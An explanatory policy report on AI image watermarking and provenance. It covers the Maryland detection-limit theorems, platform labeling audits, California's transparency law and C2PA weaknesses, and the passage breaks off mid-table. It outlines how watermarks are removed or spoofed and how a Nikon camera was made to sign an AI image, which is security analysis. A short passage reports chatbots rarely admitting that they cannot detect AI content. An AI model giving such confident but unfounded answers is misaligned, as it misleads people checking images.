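# What Mehrdad Saberi's detection limits imply for AI provenance and watermarking policy

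## What the paper proved and what it measured

Image generators can produce pictures that viewers take for photographs, so publishers, platforms and governments have looked for ways to tell the two apart. Much of what they want is provenance, the record of where content came from and how it changed. They can use three kinds of tool. A watermark is a signal that the maker of a generator hides in the content and that a matching detector can read. A content credential is a cryptographically signed record of provenance attached to the file, under a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A classifier-based detector is a model that judges from the image alone whether AI made it, without relying on a planted mark or anyone's cooperation.

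By the summer of 2023, watermarking had more momentum than other ways of identifying AI-generated content. Leading AI companies had just promised the White House a system of this kind, and Google announced its own image watermark, SynthID, in August. In September, *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2023) proved a mathematical limit on how well subtle watermarks can survive tampering and reported breaking every watermarking method tested. The seven authors, all at the University of Maryland, published the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024. They make no policy recommendation. Their proof and experiments support rather different conclusions, so the two are best considered separately.

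### The two errors and Theorem 1

A watermark detector's evasion error is the share of watermarked images that it classifies as unmarked, and its spoofing error is the share of unmarked images that it classifies as watermarked. Spoofing error includes every such false alarm, whether or not anyone tried to fool the detector. A detector that flags nothing has an evasion error of 1 and a spoofing error of 0, and one that guesses by coin toss has 0.5 of each. Both detectors are useless, and their errors add up to 1. A perfect detector's errors add up to 0.

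Theorem 1 puts a floor under that sum once someone has tampered with the images by diffusion purification, which means adding random noise to a picture and then removing it with a denoising model. Saberi and colleagues prove that, for any detector $D$,

$$e_0(\mathcal{F}^t, D) + e_1(\mathcal{R}^t, D) \;\geq\; 1 - \mathrm{erf}\left(\frac{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\; W(\mathcal{R},\mathcal{F})}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}\right)$$

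Here $e_0$ is the evasion error and $e_1$ the spoofing error. $\mathcal{F}$ is the collection of watermarked images and $\mathcal{R}$ the collection of unmarked ones. The superscript $t$ denotes the same collections after the treatment, with a larger $t$ for more noise. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average change needed to turn one collection into the other. $\bar{\alpha}_t$ measures how much of the original picture survives the noise, from 1 (all of it) down to 0 (none). The Gauss error function, erf, rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows, reaching 0.52 at 0.5, 0.84 at 1 and 0.995 at 2. So the floor is high when the mark is small or the noise heavy, and it falls fast as the mark gets bigger.

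Adding noise to a picture can produce many different grainy pictures. If a picture and its watermarked version differ by little compared with the spread of the noise, their possible results overlap, and no test can settle which of the two a grainy picture in the overlap came from. For Gaussian noise, the size of the overlap is exactly the right-hand side of the formula, with the distance between the two pictures in place of $W$. Saberi and colleagues then pair up the watermarked and unwatermarked collections in whatever way makes the average distance smallest, which gives $W$ by definition, and use the concavity of erf to pass from an average over pairs to one expression in $W$. The final denoising step cannot restore a distinction that the noise has erased, because the denoiser has only the grainy picture to work from.

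The theorem doesn't depend on how the detector works or which denoiser the attacker picks, so it also covers detectors that nobody has built yet. The spoofing error in the formula is the error on unmarked images that have also been treated. The theorem therefore limits how well a detector can tell watermarked from unmarked images after treatment, but it sets no minimum rate of false alarms on untreated images. For example, a detector that flagged every image with traces of denoising would catch all the treated watermarked images, but its spoofing error under Theorem 1 would be 1 because it would also flag every treated photograph. It could still make very few errors on untreated photographs.

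### How much the bound guarantees

To turn the formula into numbers, take the noise schedule for which Saberi and colleagues plot their bound, assume the usual 1,000 steps, and stop a fifth of the way through. That makes $\bar{\alpha}$ about 0.68. A distance of 1 then gives a minimum error sum of 0.465, so that a detector which holds its spoofing error to 1% must miss at least 45% of the treated watermarked images. At a distance of 2 the minimum falls to 0.14, and at 4.19 to 0.002. (These are calculations from the paper's formula; the authors do not report them.)

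The smallest average distance that Saberi and coauthors measured between images and their watermarked copies was 4.19, for a method called RivaGAN. At that distance, the formula guarantees at least two errors in a thousand, counting both kinds together, and it guarantees fewer for the other methods they measured.

Saberi and colleagues nevertheless call the bound "considerable" at real-world distances, and they could be right. They matched each image with its own marked copy because the exact Wasserstein distance takes a lot of computation. A better pairing of the two collections may exist, so the measured average is an upper limit on $W$. How far the true value lies below 4.19 is unknown. The pixel scale, however, could make the bound weaker. The paper does not state whether the distances assume pixel values from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1, and many diffusion models use the wider range. If the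 measurements are on the narrow scale and the noise is on the wide one, every distance doubles, and the guaranteed error for RivaGAN drops to about one in a billion.

### What the experiments found

The experiments avoid this problem because they measure what real detectors do. Saberi and colleagues took 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and watermarked counterparts from seven methods, then applied the noise treatment. They scored each detector by AUROC, which summarizes its performance across all possible thresholds. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows their results at the noise level used in the calculation above, alongside the measured distances and the floor that follows from them.

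| Watermark | Average distance from unmarked image | Minimum error sum from Theorem 1 | AUROC after the noise treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN | 4.19 | 0.002 | 0.62 |
| DwtDctSvd | 5.54 | below 0.0001 | 0.56 |
| DwtDct | 5.59 | below 0.0001 | 0.54 |
| WatermarkDM | 7.26 | below 0.000001 | 0.64 |
| MBRS | not given | – | 0.61 |
| StegaStamp | 17.40 | effectively 0 | 0.97 |
| TreeRing | 117.58 | effectively 0 | 0.98 |

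Five of the seven watermarks are close to useless after the treatment. Blurring, compressing or purifying the images once more did not restore them, and their AUROC stayed below 0.65. With only a hundred images of each kind, an AUROC near 0.6 has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so the ranking among the five means little, but the gap between them and StegaStamp is far too wide to be chance.

The last two columns suggest that the theorem does not explain the failures. An inequality elsewhere in the paper converts an error sum into a ceiling on AUROC. Under that inequality, $W$ would have to be about 0.23 to force a score of 0.62, which is roughly one-eighteenth of RivaGAN's measured average. The true distance may be that small, but Theorem 1 limits the best possible detector, and the detectors of 2023 were more likely far from the best possible and failed well before they reached the limit.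 For the marks in the study, the experiments are more informative than the theorem, and they show a weakness of particular methods. At these distances, the theorem still allows for a better detector of marks of the same size.

The failures were mostly evasion errors, because the treatment lowered the detectors' confidence in watermarked images without consistently raising it for unmarked ones. The treatment also made the images less faithful to the originals. Saberi and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, but on a common index of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the treated images scored between 0.72 and 0.75 for every method except TreeRing, which scored 0.86. Heavier noise lowered StegaStamp's AUROC to 0.78, but Saberi and colleagues concede that this much noise may alter images too much for some uses.

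Saberi's team used a second attack on TreeRing and StegaStamp, the two watermarks that had withstood the first. It learns from examples what separates marked from unmarked images, then makes small changes that mislead the real detector. The attack reduced TreeRing's AUROC to 0.14. A score that far below 0.5 means that the detector usually rated unmarked images as more likely to be watermarked than marked ones, because the attack had altered both kinds. StegaStamp's detector fell to the level of guessing only when the changes were large enough that a viewer might notice them. A third attack added a watermark's signal to real photographs so that detectors would flag them. Every method tested against it lost accuracy, RivaGAN least. The team suggests that someone could use this attack to damage a company's reputation by making an obscene photograph look like the output of its model.

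### Low and high perturbation

Saberi and colleagues call watermarks that change an image little "low-perturbation" and put StegaStamp and TreeRing in a "high-perturbation" group. High-perturbation marks are not necessarily visible, and the papers that introduced StegaStamp and TreeRing both have "invisible" in their titles. Some of the press nonetheless took the distinction to be between invisible and visible marks. Tech Brew's *Is trying to watermark AI images a losing battle?* (2023) described high-perturbation marks as "actually visible", and TRAILS's *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*, a university AI institute's copy of Wired's report, described low-perturbation marks as "invisible to the naked eye". The mistake is understandable because Saberi and colleagues' paper notes that earlier work calls low-perturbation marks invisible.

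TreeRing puts its watermark in the random noise from which a generator starts, so the generator makes a somewhat different picture from the one it would otherwise have made. The pixel distance between the two pictures is very large, but neither has a visible mark. In a compressed representation of the images, StegaStamp's average change is 118 and TreeRing's is 53, the opposite order from the pixel figures. A version of Theorem 1 also holds in such representations.

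It is unclear whether SynthID is a low-perturbation or high-perturbation watermark. Tech Brew classed it as low-perturbation, while the University of Maryland's *Watermarks Aren't the Silver Bullet for AI Misinformation* classes it as high-perturbation. Saberi and colleagues did not test it, and its invisibility alone is not enough to determine which it is.

Saberi and his colleagues are more guarded about the future than the headlines were. They write that a robust watermark is "challenging, but not necessarily impossible", and that it would need to change the image enough, resist being learned by a simple classifier, and withstand signals copied from other marked images.

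### Detectors that look for no mark

Theorem 2 carries the same reasoning over to classifier-based detectors. Such a detector first turns an image into an internal representation, a list of numbers, and then decides on that basis. Saberi and colleagues call it $(\sigma, \alpha)$-robust if noise of size $\sigma$ in the representation leaves its verdict unchanged with probability at least $1-\alpha$. They then prove that

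$$\mathrm{AUROC}(D) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(\psi - \frac{\psi^2}{2}\right) + \frac{1+2\alpha-2\alpha^2}{2(1-\alpha)}, \qquad \psi = \mathrm{erf}\left(\frac{W_\phi}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $W_\phi$ is the Wasserstein distance between real and fake images in the representation, and the expression for $\psi$ holds for Gaussian noise. What matters is the ratio of that distance to the noise the detector must tolerate. With $\alpha$ at 1%, a ratio of 2 caps AUROC at 0.97, a ratio of 1 at 0.83 and a ratio of one half at 0.69. A detector can buy robustness only by giving up accuracy, and the price rises as generators improve and fakes move closer to real images. In experiments on manipulated faces, the detectors that tolerated more noise did score lower.

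This argument is incomplete as a forecast, though, because the distance between real and fake images depends on the representation, which the detector's builder chooses. Two images that look alike to a person may be far apart in that representation, and Saberi and colleagues show that slight changes to the pixels can move an image a long way. The theorem therefore does not rule out a representation that keeps real and fake images well separated.

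Later tests give some support to both sides. In *Fake It Until You Break It* (2024), Mavali, Ricker and colleagues attacked detectors without access to their inner workings, with the kind of post-processing social media platforms apply, and concluded that the risks of relying on such detectors can outweigh the benefits. A later version, *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024), covers five attacks on four leading detectors over 1,500 images, some from OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also reports that a simple defence made the detectors much more robust against the strongest attack.

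### Watermarks in use

SynthID, Google's watermark, which the Maryland group did not test, has become the most important one since 2023. Google DeepMind's *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that it had been used to mark over ten billion images and video frames. In the spring of 2026, Google announced that people had made more than 100 billion AI images and videos with its tools, according to Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026). OpenAI and the Korean company Kakao now use SynthID too, according to *SynthID* (2026), by the Spanish fact-checkers at Maldita.es. Google opened its detector to the public worldwide on 7 October 2026 (Romero, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, 2026).

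SynthID performs very well after ordinary edits. Gowal and colleagues applied 30 common edits, such as crops, rotations, filters, compression and overlaid text, to 10,000 ImageNet photographs. At a threshold that would falsely flag 0.1% of unmarked images, SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, detected 99.98% of the marked ones. With each edit at its harshest setting, it detected 99.72%. Under the same two conditions, the best competing method detected 90.62% and 83.37%, and StegaStamp detected about 72% and 67%.

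These are edits, however, and the main results include no deliberate attack of the kind Saberi and colleagues ran, so the two sets of numbers do not contradict each other. Gowal and colleagues distinguish robustness to everyday changes from security against an adversary. They call perfect security impossible and aim to make the key attacks as difficult and expensive as they can. Part of their plan was to restrict access to the detector, which in 2025 was open only to trusted testers. They also accept the trade-off behind Theorem 1, writing that it would be trivial to make a watermark robust if it did not have to be invisible. Their example is StegaStamp, which produced the most visible flaws of any method in their study, which collected 10,000 human ratings for each method.

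They also object to AUROC, because a detector that checks images for the whole web has to run at a false-alarm rate far below 1%, and AUROC averages over thresholds that no such service would use. A detector with a score of 0.98, like TreeRing's after the noise treatment, can still miss many watermarked images at a strict threshold. If anything, then, the Maryland table makes the surviving watermarks look more robust than they are.

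Outside researchers have since attacked the deployed systems. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* describes a method, presented at a leading security conference in 2025, that removed watermarks, including SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature, more than half the time and required no knowledge of how they worked. In *MarkNull* (2026), SynthID failed under the stronger attacks, but the test used only 20 images, too few for a reliable failure rate. Together, the two results still make it hard to argue that deployment at scale has solved the problem from 2023. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey of the field, lists the robustness of TreeRing-type watermarks among the topics that nobody has yet studied comprehensively.

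Spoofing error has also occurred in practice, apparently without an attacker. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found five images shared by politicians that Google's detector had flagged as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the detector. The posters' denials don't prove that the flags were wrong, and five images are not enough to estimate an error rate. But even a low rate could cause trouble. At 0.1%, a service that checks a million unmarked pictures would wrongly flag a thousand of them. Gowal and colleagues point out that a company can update its detector at any time, so this kind of error can be corrected. The company cannot change the marks on images already in circulation.

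## The 2023 White House commitments and platform labels

On 21 July 2023, two months before the Maryland results appeared, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The fifth commitment covers marking AI-generated content.

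### What the companies promised

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to develop "robust mechanisms, including provenance and/or watermarking systems" for audio and visual content. The "and/or" means that either signed metadata or a watermark is enough on its own. The mark should identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user. The companies also promised to develop tools for checking whether an item came from their own system and to cooperate on a common technical framework.

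The commitment excludes text, content that people can easily tell from reality, and content that a company deliberately made recognizable, such as the default voice of an AI assistant. It covers only systems that a company introduces after developing its watermark, and it sets no deadline for developing one. It also covers only models more powerful than the best of mid-2023, which for images meant DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 generator.

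The commitments do not define "robust". The companies accepted no maximum error rate, no list of attacks that a mark must survive and no outside test. More broadly, the Associated Press noted on the day of the announcement, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), that the commitments did not say who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. No company agreed to recognize another company's marks. Someone with a picture of unknown origin would therefore have to try each company's tool, and even if every result were negative, the picture could still have come from a generator outside the group.

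A week later, *Bravo to AI Companies That Agreed to Voluntary Commitments*, an open letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, singled out watermarking as a promise concrete enough to test the voluntary approach. This was only partly right, because anyone can check whether a company has a watermark, but nobody can check whether it is as robust as the company promised without an agreed error rate or attack to test it against.

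### What came of the promise

Many signatories adopted content credentials, and Google built SynthID. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), OpenAI put credentials, a visible logo and an invisible mark on videos from its Sora app, but only OpenAI could read the invisible mark. The Post also reported that the version of Sora for software developers added neither the logo nor the credentials.

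Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, four of them on provenance, and gave a point wherever a company's public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Provenance scored highest, at 92.2% against an average of 52% across the whole rubric. That score is partly inflated because companies that make no audio or visual models got the points automatically. Among the seven that do make them, the average was 83.9%, still higher than for any other commitment, although Apple scored zero.

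These scores measure disclosure, because Wang and colleagues relied on what companies had published and tested no watermarks. A company could therefore get a full score with a watermark that the Maryland noise treatment would erase. Wang and colleagues also criticize the White House for creating no mechanism to monitor the commitments.

The promised checking tools have been slow to arrive. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 large providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe, for Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* (August 2026). They found no dedicated public detector for seven of the providers. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognized all the images from its own generator. Some of the 13 never signed the 2023 commitments, so these results only partly measure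 whether the signatories kept their promise. People who turn to a chatbot instead may get a confident but unfounded answer. When NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, none of them disclosed in more than 13% of cases that it could not detect AI content. Gemini did recognize Google's own images in all five tests with the visible mark removed.

The Biden administration meant the commitments as a stopgap. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them "an important bridge to government action" and said the administration was preparing an executive order. Biden signed the order in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025. In late September 2026, top AI executives met Trump to endorse a federal approach that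 favours self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The companies had said they would keep the commitments until regulations covered substantially the same issues. California and the European Union are now introducing such regulations for marking AI content.

### How platforms decide what to label

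A mark is of little use to viewers unless the platform displaying the image reads it and shows a label. The 2023 commitments do not cover this labeling, although Google owns YouTube, Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and Microsoft owns LinkedIn. In 2024, outside those commitments, TikTok and LinkedIn said they would use content credentials to label AI video, and Meta said it would use them for images.

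An uploader's declaration, metadata in the file, or a detector can trigger a label. Platforms have relied mostly on the declaration, which uploaders do not always make, as The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) reported. Someone who wants to deceive has good reason not to make it. One unlabelled TikTok video, with what sounded like Trump berating the Cabinet, drew more than three million views within days.

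Labeling by metadata doesn't depend on the uploader's honesty, but the metadata has to survive the upload and the platform has to be able to read its format. Detectors for invisible watermarks were still closed to the public in late 2025. The Washington Post described tools that judge from the image alone as unreliable and little used by platforms.

The Post's reporters tested the metadata approach in October 2025. They made one video with Sora, confirmed that its credentials named OpenAI and generative AI, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube added any disclosure, which did not mention AI and was visible only if a viewer clicked on the description. A test of one video cannot establish a failure rate, and Meta and Pinterest had promised labels only for images. But chance is unlikely to explain why every platform removed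 the credentials.

Indicator ran a larger audit that same month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best on images, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own generators, and TikTok labelled only content made with its in-app tool.

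Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026) tested platforms with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found that every platform except Instagram had improved. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), from IPTC, the body that sets metadata standards for the news industry, helps explain the pattern. OpenAI and Google record AI origin inside a C2PA content credential but use different versions of the standard, while Meta puts a plain tag in the file's ordinary photo metadata.

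| Platform | AI posts labelled, March 2026 | Gaps that IPTC identified |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Missed Meta's content |
| Pinterest | 67% | Missed Google's version of the credential |
| YouTube | about 50% | Missed Meta's content |
| TikTok | about a third | Missed Meta's content |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | Apparently reads the plain tag but not C2PA |

LinkedIn labelled everything from two of the three generators and nothing from the third, which accounts for its 67%. The test involved no attacker, and the tester picked generators whose makers have promised to mark their output. The limits in the Maryland paper therefore cannot explain the failures, and a stronger watermark would not have fixed them unless the platforms had also checked for it. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law on the subject, told Indicator that the results showed voluntary commitments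 by these companies "cannot be taken seriously". The improvement since October suggests that the commitments have some effect, but binding rules were already on the way by then.

### Meta's "Made with AI" label

Platforms can also label the wrong pictures. Meta introduced a prominent "Made with AI" label in May 2024, and photographers soon found it on their own photographs. A guide for Instagram creators from iShort attributes this to noise removal with Adobe's generative tools, but it is a weak source and the only one found for the cause. By late 2024 Meta had renamed the label "AI info" and, at least for edited pictures, moved it into a menu.

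If that account is right, the metadata correctly recorded that an AI tool had been used on the file, but Meta worded its label as if AI had made the picture, so the mistake came from the wording rather than a detector. A watermark that nobody could remove would have caused the same problem. Meta's remedy of moving the label into a menu also made it less useful for warning people about pictures that really are fake.

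### What California will require of platforms

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and extended it to platforms in 2025. The platform rules take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users, according to the text in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025). Such a platform must:

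- check whether content carries provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard;
- show users clearly when such data reliably indicates that AI generated or substantially altered the content, or that a camera or other device captured it, and name the system or device;
- let users inspect the data;
- not knowingly strip the data, as far as this is technically feasible.

Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation.

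These duties match the faults that the Post and Indicator found. They do not require a platform to run a classifier or to label content that arrives without provenance data. They also seem not to cover a company's proprietary watermark unless it follows a widely adopted standard.

The state amended the act again on 30 September 2026 through SB 1000, which took effect immediately. The bill does not change the platform section, but it narrows the definition of provenance data to formats that comply with such standards or work with them (CalMatters, 2026). Most of its changes concern the makers of generators. They no longer have to offer users a visible label, and the act now applies to them whatever their size, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Their hidden mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with",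 to the extent technically feasible. A company could cite the Maryland results as evidence that a mark this strong is not feasible.

In a statement printed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, had already conceded that some marking methods cannot yet withstand spoofing or added noise, two of the Maryland attacks. Becker also warned that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic.

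### Whether a breakable mark is worth having

Soheil Feizi, the Maryland paper's senior author, went further than the paper. Feizi told Tech Brew that some people say an unreliable watermark still gives some information, "but the argument here is that it actually provides zero information." Feizi also doubted that watermarking was a good use of companies' resources.

In the Wired article that TRAILS republished, Hany Farid, who studies image forensics at Berkeley, replied that nobody thinks watermarking alone will suffice, but that robust watermarking is part of the solution when combined with other technologies. Tom Goldstein, Feizi's colleague at Maryland, thought it fine for a system to "only detect some things". In his view, watermarks reduce harm by catching low-effort fakes, even though sophisticated actors will always get past them. Goldstein had a stake in the matter because he co-invented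 TreeRing, which Feizi's group attacked.

An example with invented numbers helps distinguish these positions. Suppose a platform receives a million pictures, 20% of them made by AI. Generators watermarked 60% of the AI pictures. The detector finds 95% of the watermarks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the pictures without one.

| Invented example | Pictures | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
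| AI-made, watermarked | 120,000 | 114,000 | 6,000 |
| AI-made, no watermark | 80,000 | 80 | 79,920 |
| Not AI-made | 800,000 | 800 | 799,200 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 114,880 | 885,120 |

A flagged picture is AI-made 99.3% of the time. If a picture isn't flagged, the chance that AI made it falls only from 20% to 9.7%, which supports Becker's worry about unlabelled content. Most of the AI pictures that go unflagged never had a watermark, so detecting every watermark would only lower the 9.7% to 9.1%. Watermarking 90% of AI pictures instead of 60% would lower it to 3.5%. If the platform caught only 33% of the watermarked pictures, the overall rate in Indicator's first audit, an unflagged picture would have a 16.7% chance of being AI-made.

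Feizi's claim can be put exactly. Let $c$ be the share of AI pictures that carry a watermark, $e_0$ the evasion error and $e_1$ the spoofing error. If the detector treats all unmarked pictures alike, then

$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{AI}) - P(\text{flag} \mid \text{not AI}) = c\,(1 - e_0 - e_1)$$

The result gives no information when this difference is zero. As long as some content is marked, that happens exactly when the two error rates add up to 1. In the example, they add up to 0.051, and the difference is 0.57.

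Feizi may well be right about determined attackers. If a detector flags 0.1% of unmarked pictures and, after the noise treatment, only 0.1% of marked ones, its false positive and false negative rates add up to 100%, and it can't tell the two groups apart. Five of the seven watermarks in the Maryland tests came fairly close to that. Feizi's claim is false for ordinary uploads, at least by Google's own figures, which put SynthID's two error rates at less than 0.5% combined, even after harsh everyday edits.

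A platform gets both kinds of upload mixed together. If attackers removed the watermarks from half of the marked pictures in the example, so that the detector flagged those pictures no more often than unmarked ones, a flag would still be right 98.6% of the time, because removing marks creates no false flags. The chance that an unflagged picture was AI-made would rise to 15.2%. So Goldstein's defence still holds when many watermarks are removed, provided that nobody treats the absence of a flag as proof that a picture is not AI-made.

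Spoofing does more to make flags unreliable. If attackers copied the watermark onto 1% of the genuine pictures, and the detector picked up those marks as well as any others, false flags on genuine pictures would rise from 800 to 8,392 and 93.1% of flags would be correct. At 10%, only about 60% would be correct. Attackers would also target the few photographs worth discrediting, such as a genuine picture of a politician taking a bribe, rather than choosing at random. Most flags on those photographs could be wrong even if the platform's average accuracy barely changed.

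## C2PA content credentials and the case for combining methods

The Maryland team showed in 2023 that an attacker can copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph without knowing any secret. Content credentials can't be forged this way, because nobody can sign a record in a company's name without the company's private key. But credentials are much easier to lose than watermarks, so several groups, including Saberi's, have tried linking watermarks to signed records or to databases of known images.

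### How signing works

When a camera, editor or image generator that supports C2PA saves a picture, it also writes a manifest, a list of statements about what made the file, when, whether AI was involved and what edits followed. C2PA requires every manifest to include a hash of the file, a short code that comes out completely different if even one bit changes. The camera or program computes this hash, then signs the manifest with a private key and attaches a certificate that identifies the key's owner.

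*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), breaks the check into three steps. The checking program first looks for a signed manifest. It then confirms that the signer is on a list of trusted signers and that the signature is valid, which it won't be if someone has rewritten the manifest's statements. Finally, it recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. The two hashes differ if someone has changed the picture.

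Theorem 1 doesn't apply to this signature check, because the check doesn't depend on how alike the pictures look. Two pictures that differ in a single pixel have unrelated hashes, and someone who imitates a signed picture perfectly still lacks the signing key.

C2PA credentials protect against forgery but not removal, since a screenshot is enough to lose them. Someone can strip the credentials from a whole collection without a diffusion model, which makes the checker as useless as a watermark detector that flags nothing. Most genuine photographs also have no credentials, so a missing credential doesn't show whether an image is genuine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a manifest evidence when present and "silent when absent".

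A valid credential shows only who vouches for its statements, and the signer may be wrong or lying. *Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that a signing app can verify which pixels it received but not whether they came from the camera's sensor.

### Nikon's revoked certificates

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025 and confirmed a fault in the feature on 4 September. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode would sign a picture from a camera that had no certificate. Horshack then used AI to generate a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's raw format and got the camera to produce an exact copy with a valid signature.

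Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would revoke the certificates it had issued. Cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing pictures until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud service. Verification programs were a bigger problem, because by default they did not check whether a certificate had been revoked. When Horshack turned that check on, the fake pictures failed verification.

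Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, date the revocation to November 2025. They found that, months later, an Adobe tool still labeled the signature on one of Horshack's AI images valid, while another tool labeled it invalid, and neither reported the revocation. C2PA's rules make checking for revocation optional because of privacy concerns. The team, which includes a US National Security Agency researcher, argues that this lets attackers use stolen keys undetected. They also argue that downloadable lists of revoked certificates, which the rules forbid, would protect privacy better than the online queries the rules allow.

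They also found that an attacker could replace the trusted timestamp on a signed file without detection. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left location data outside the part of the file that the hash covers, so they could change a photograph's recorded location without breaking its signature. An image from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. They conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

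C2PA and its members can fix these faults, unlike a mathematical limit, because they lie in the rules and products rather than in the cryptography. Version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of the team's suggestions in January 2026. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their concerns.

### Using a watermark to recover a lost record

C2PA has a procedure for finding a credential again after a website has stripped it. For an AI-generated picture, it can work like this:

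1. The generator makes the picture and hides a watermark in it that carries an identifying number. It does so before signing, because adding the watermark later would change the hash.
2. It writes a manifest stating that AI made the picture, includes the number, signs the manifest and attaches it to the file. A copy goes into an online store.
3. Someone posts the picture, or a screenshot of it, on a site that strips the manifest.
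4. A viewer's browser reads the watermark, looks up the number in the store and gets the manifest back. It checks the signature and tells the viewer that AI made the picture.

A screenshot or recompressed upload no longer matches the hash in the manifest. The signature still proves that the recovered manifest is genuine, but only the watermark connects it to the image. That connection is therefore no more secure than the watermark, and there are two ways to break it.

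**Removing the watermark.** If the watermark is unreadable, the lookup can't start. Let $s$ be the chance that a picture loses its credential and $e_0$ the watermark's evasion error. If the two losses are independent, the record is lost for a share $s \times e_0$ of pictures. The audits found that many platforms strip credentials, so we can take $s$ to be 1. If a linked watermark withstood everyday edits as reliably as Google reports SynthID does, it would recover nearly every record that platforms lose by accident. Against an attacker, $s$ is also 1, because stripping credentials is easy, and $e_0$ is as high as the attacker can make it. Links to signed records would not have protected the watermarks that the noise treatment defeated in 2023.

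If someone copies the watermark from an AI-made picture onto a real photograph, a detector on its own would label the photograph AI-made. In a linked system, the number in the watermark leads to the record of the AI-made picture, and comparing the photograph with that record can expose the mismatch. The hash alone is not enough for this comparison, because an honest copy that has been recompressed also fails to match. C2PA suggests also storing a fingerprint in the manifest, which is a compact code computed from the picture's appearance that changes little after small edits. If the photograph's fingerprint is very different from the stored one, someone has probably moved the watermark.

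In the earlier invented example, copying watermarks onto 10% of the genuine pictures left only about 60% of flags correct. If the comparison caught 95% of the copies and rejected no correct flags, that share would rise to about 96%.

However, an attacker could get around the comparison by running the genuine photograph through an AI editor, asking for a trivial change and copying the watermark from the result onto the original. The two pictures look almost the same, so their fingerprints would probably match. Linking therefore helps much less against a watermark taken from a near-duplicate than against one copied from an unrelated picture. Fingerprints also bring back a difficulty that signatures avoid, because a match depends on how alike two pictures look.

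Comparing the two layers can also catch AI images passed off as human work. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, generated 500 AI images, watermarked them and signed them with manifests that described a human edit and left out the AI origin. C2PA's rules allow the omission, so each image had a valid credential and a watermark that contradicted it. Checking both layers classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including cropped, compressed and simulated-screenshot versions. Nobody in the test tried to remove the watermark, though. An attacker who removed it would have a signed image with no watermark, just like a genuine signed photograph.

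### Microsoft's study of combined methods

Young and colleagues examined how credentials, invisible watermarks and fingerprints work together in images, audio and video. They assumed that a company generates and signs its content on secure servers, uses all three methods and keeps a database connecting them. They listed 60 possible combinations of results, such as a missing credential with a readable watermark, and rated how much confidence each justifies.

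Twenty of the 60 get a "high-confidence" rating. In 16 of these, the credential is still attached and matches the file, so the watermark and fingerprint make no difference. In the other four, the file has no attached credential or has one that doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file exactly. No result reaches high confidence through a fingerprint. The table gives the ratings for six cases, with an example of what could produce each.

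| Example | Attached credential | Record found through the watermark | Fingerprint search | Confidence |
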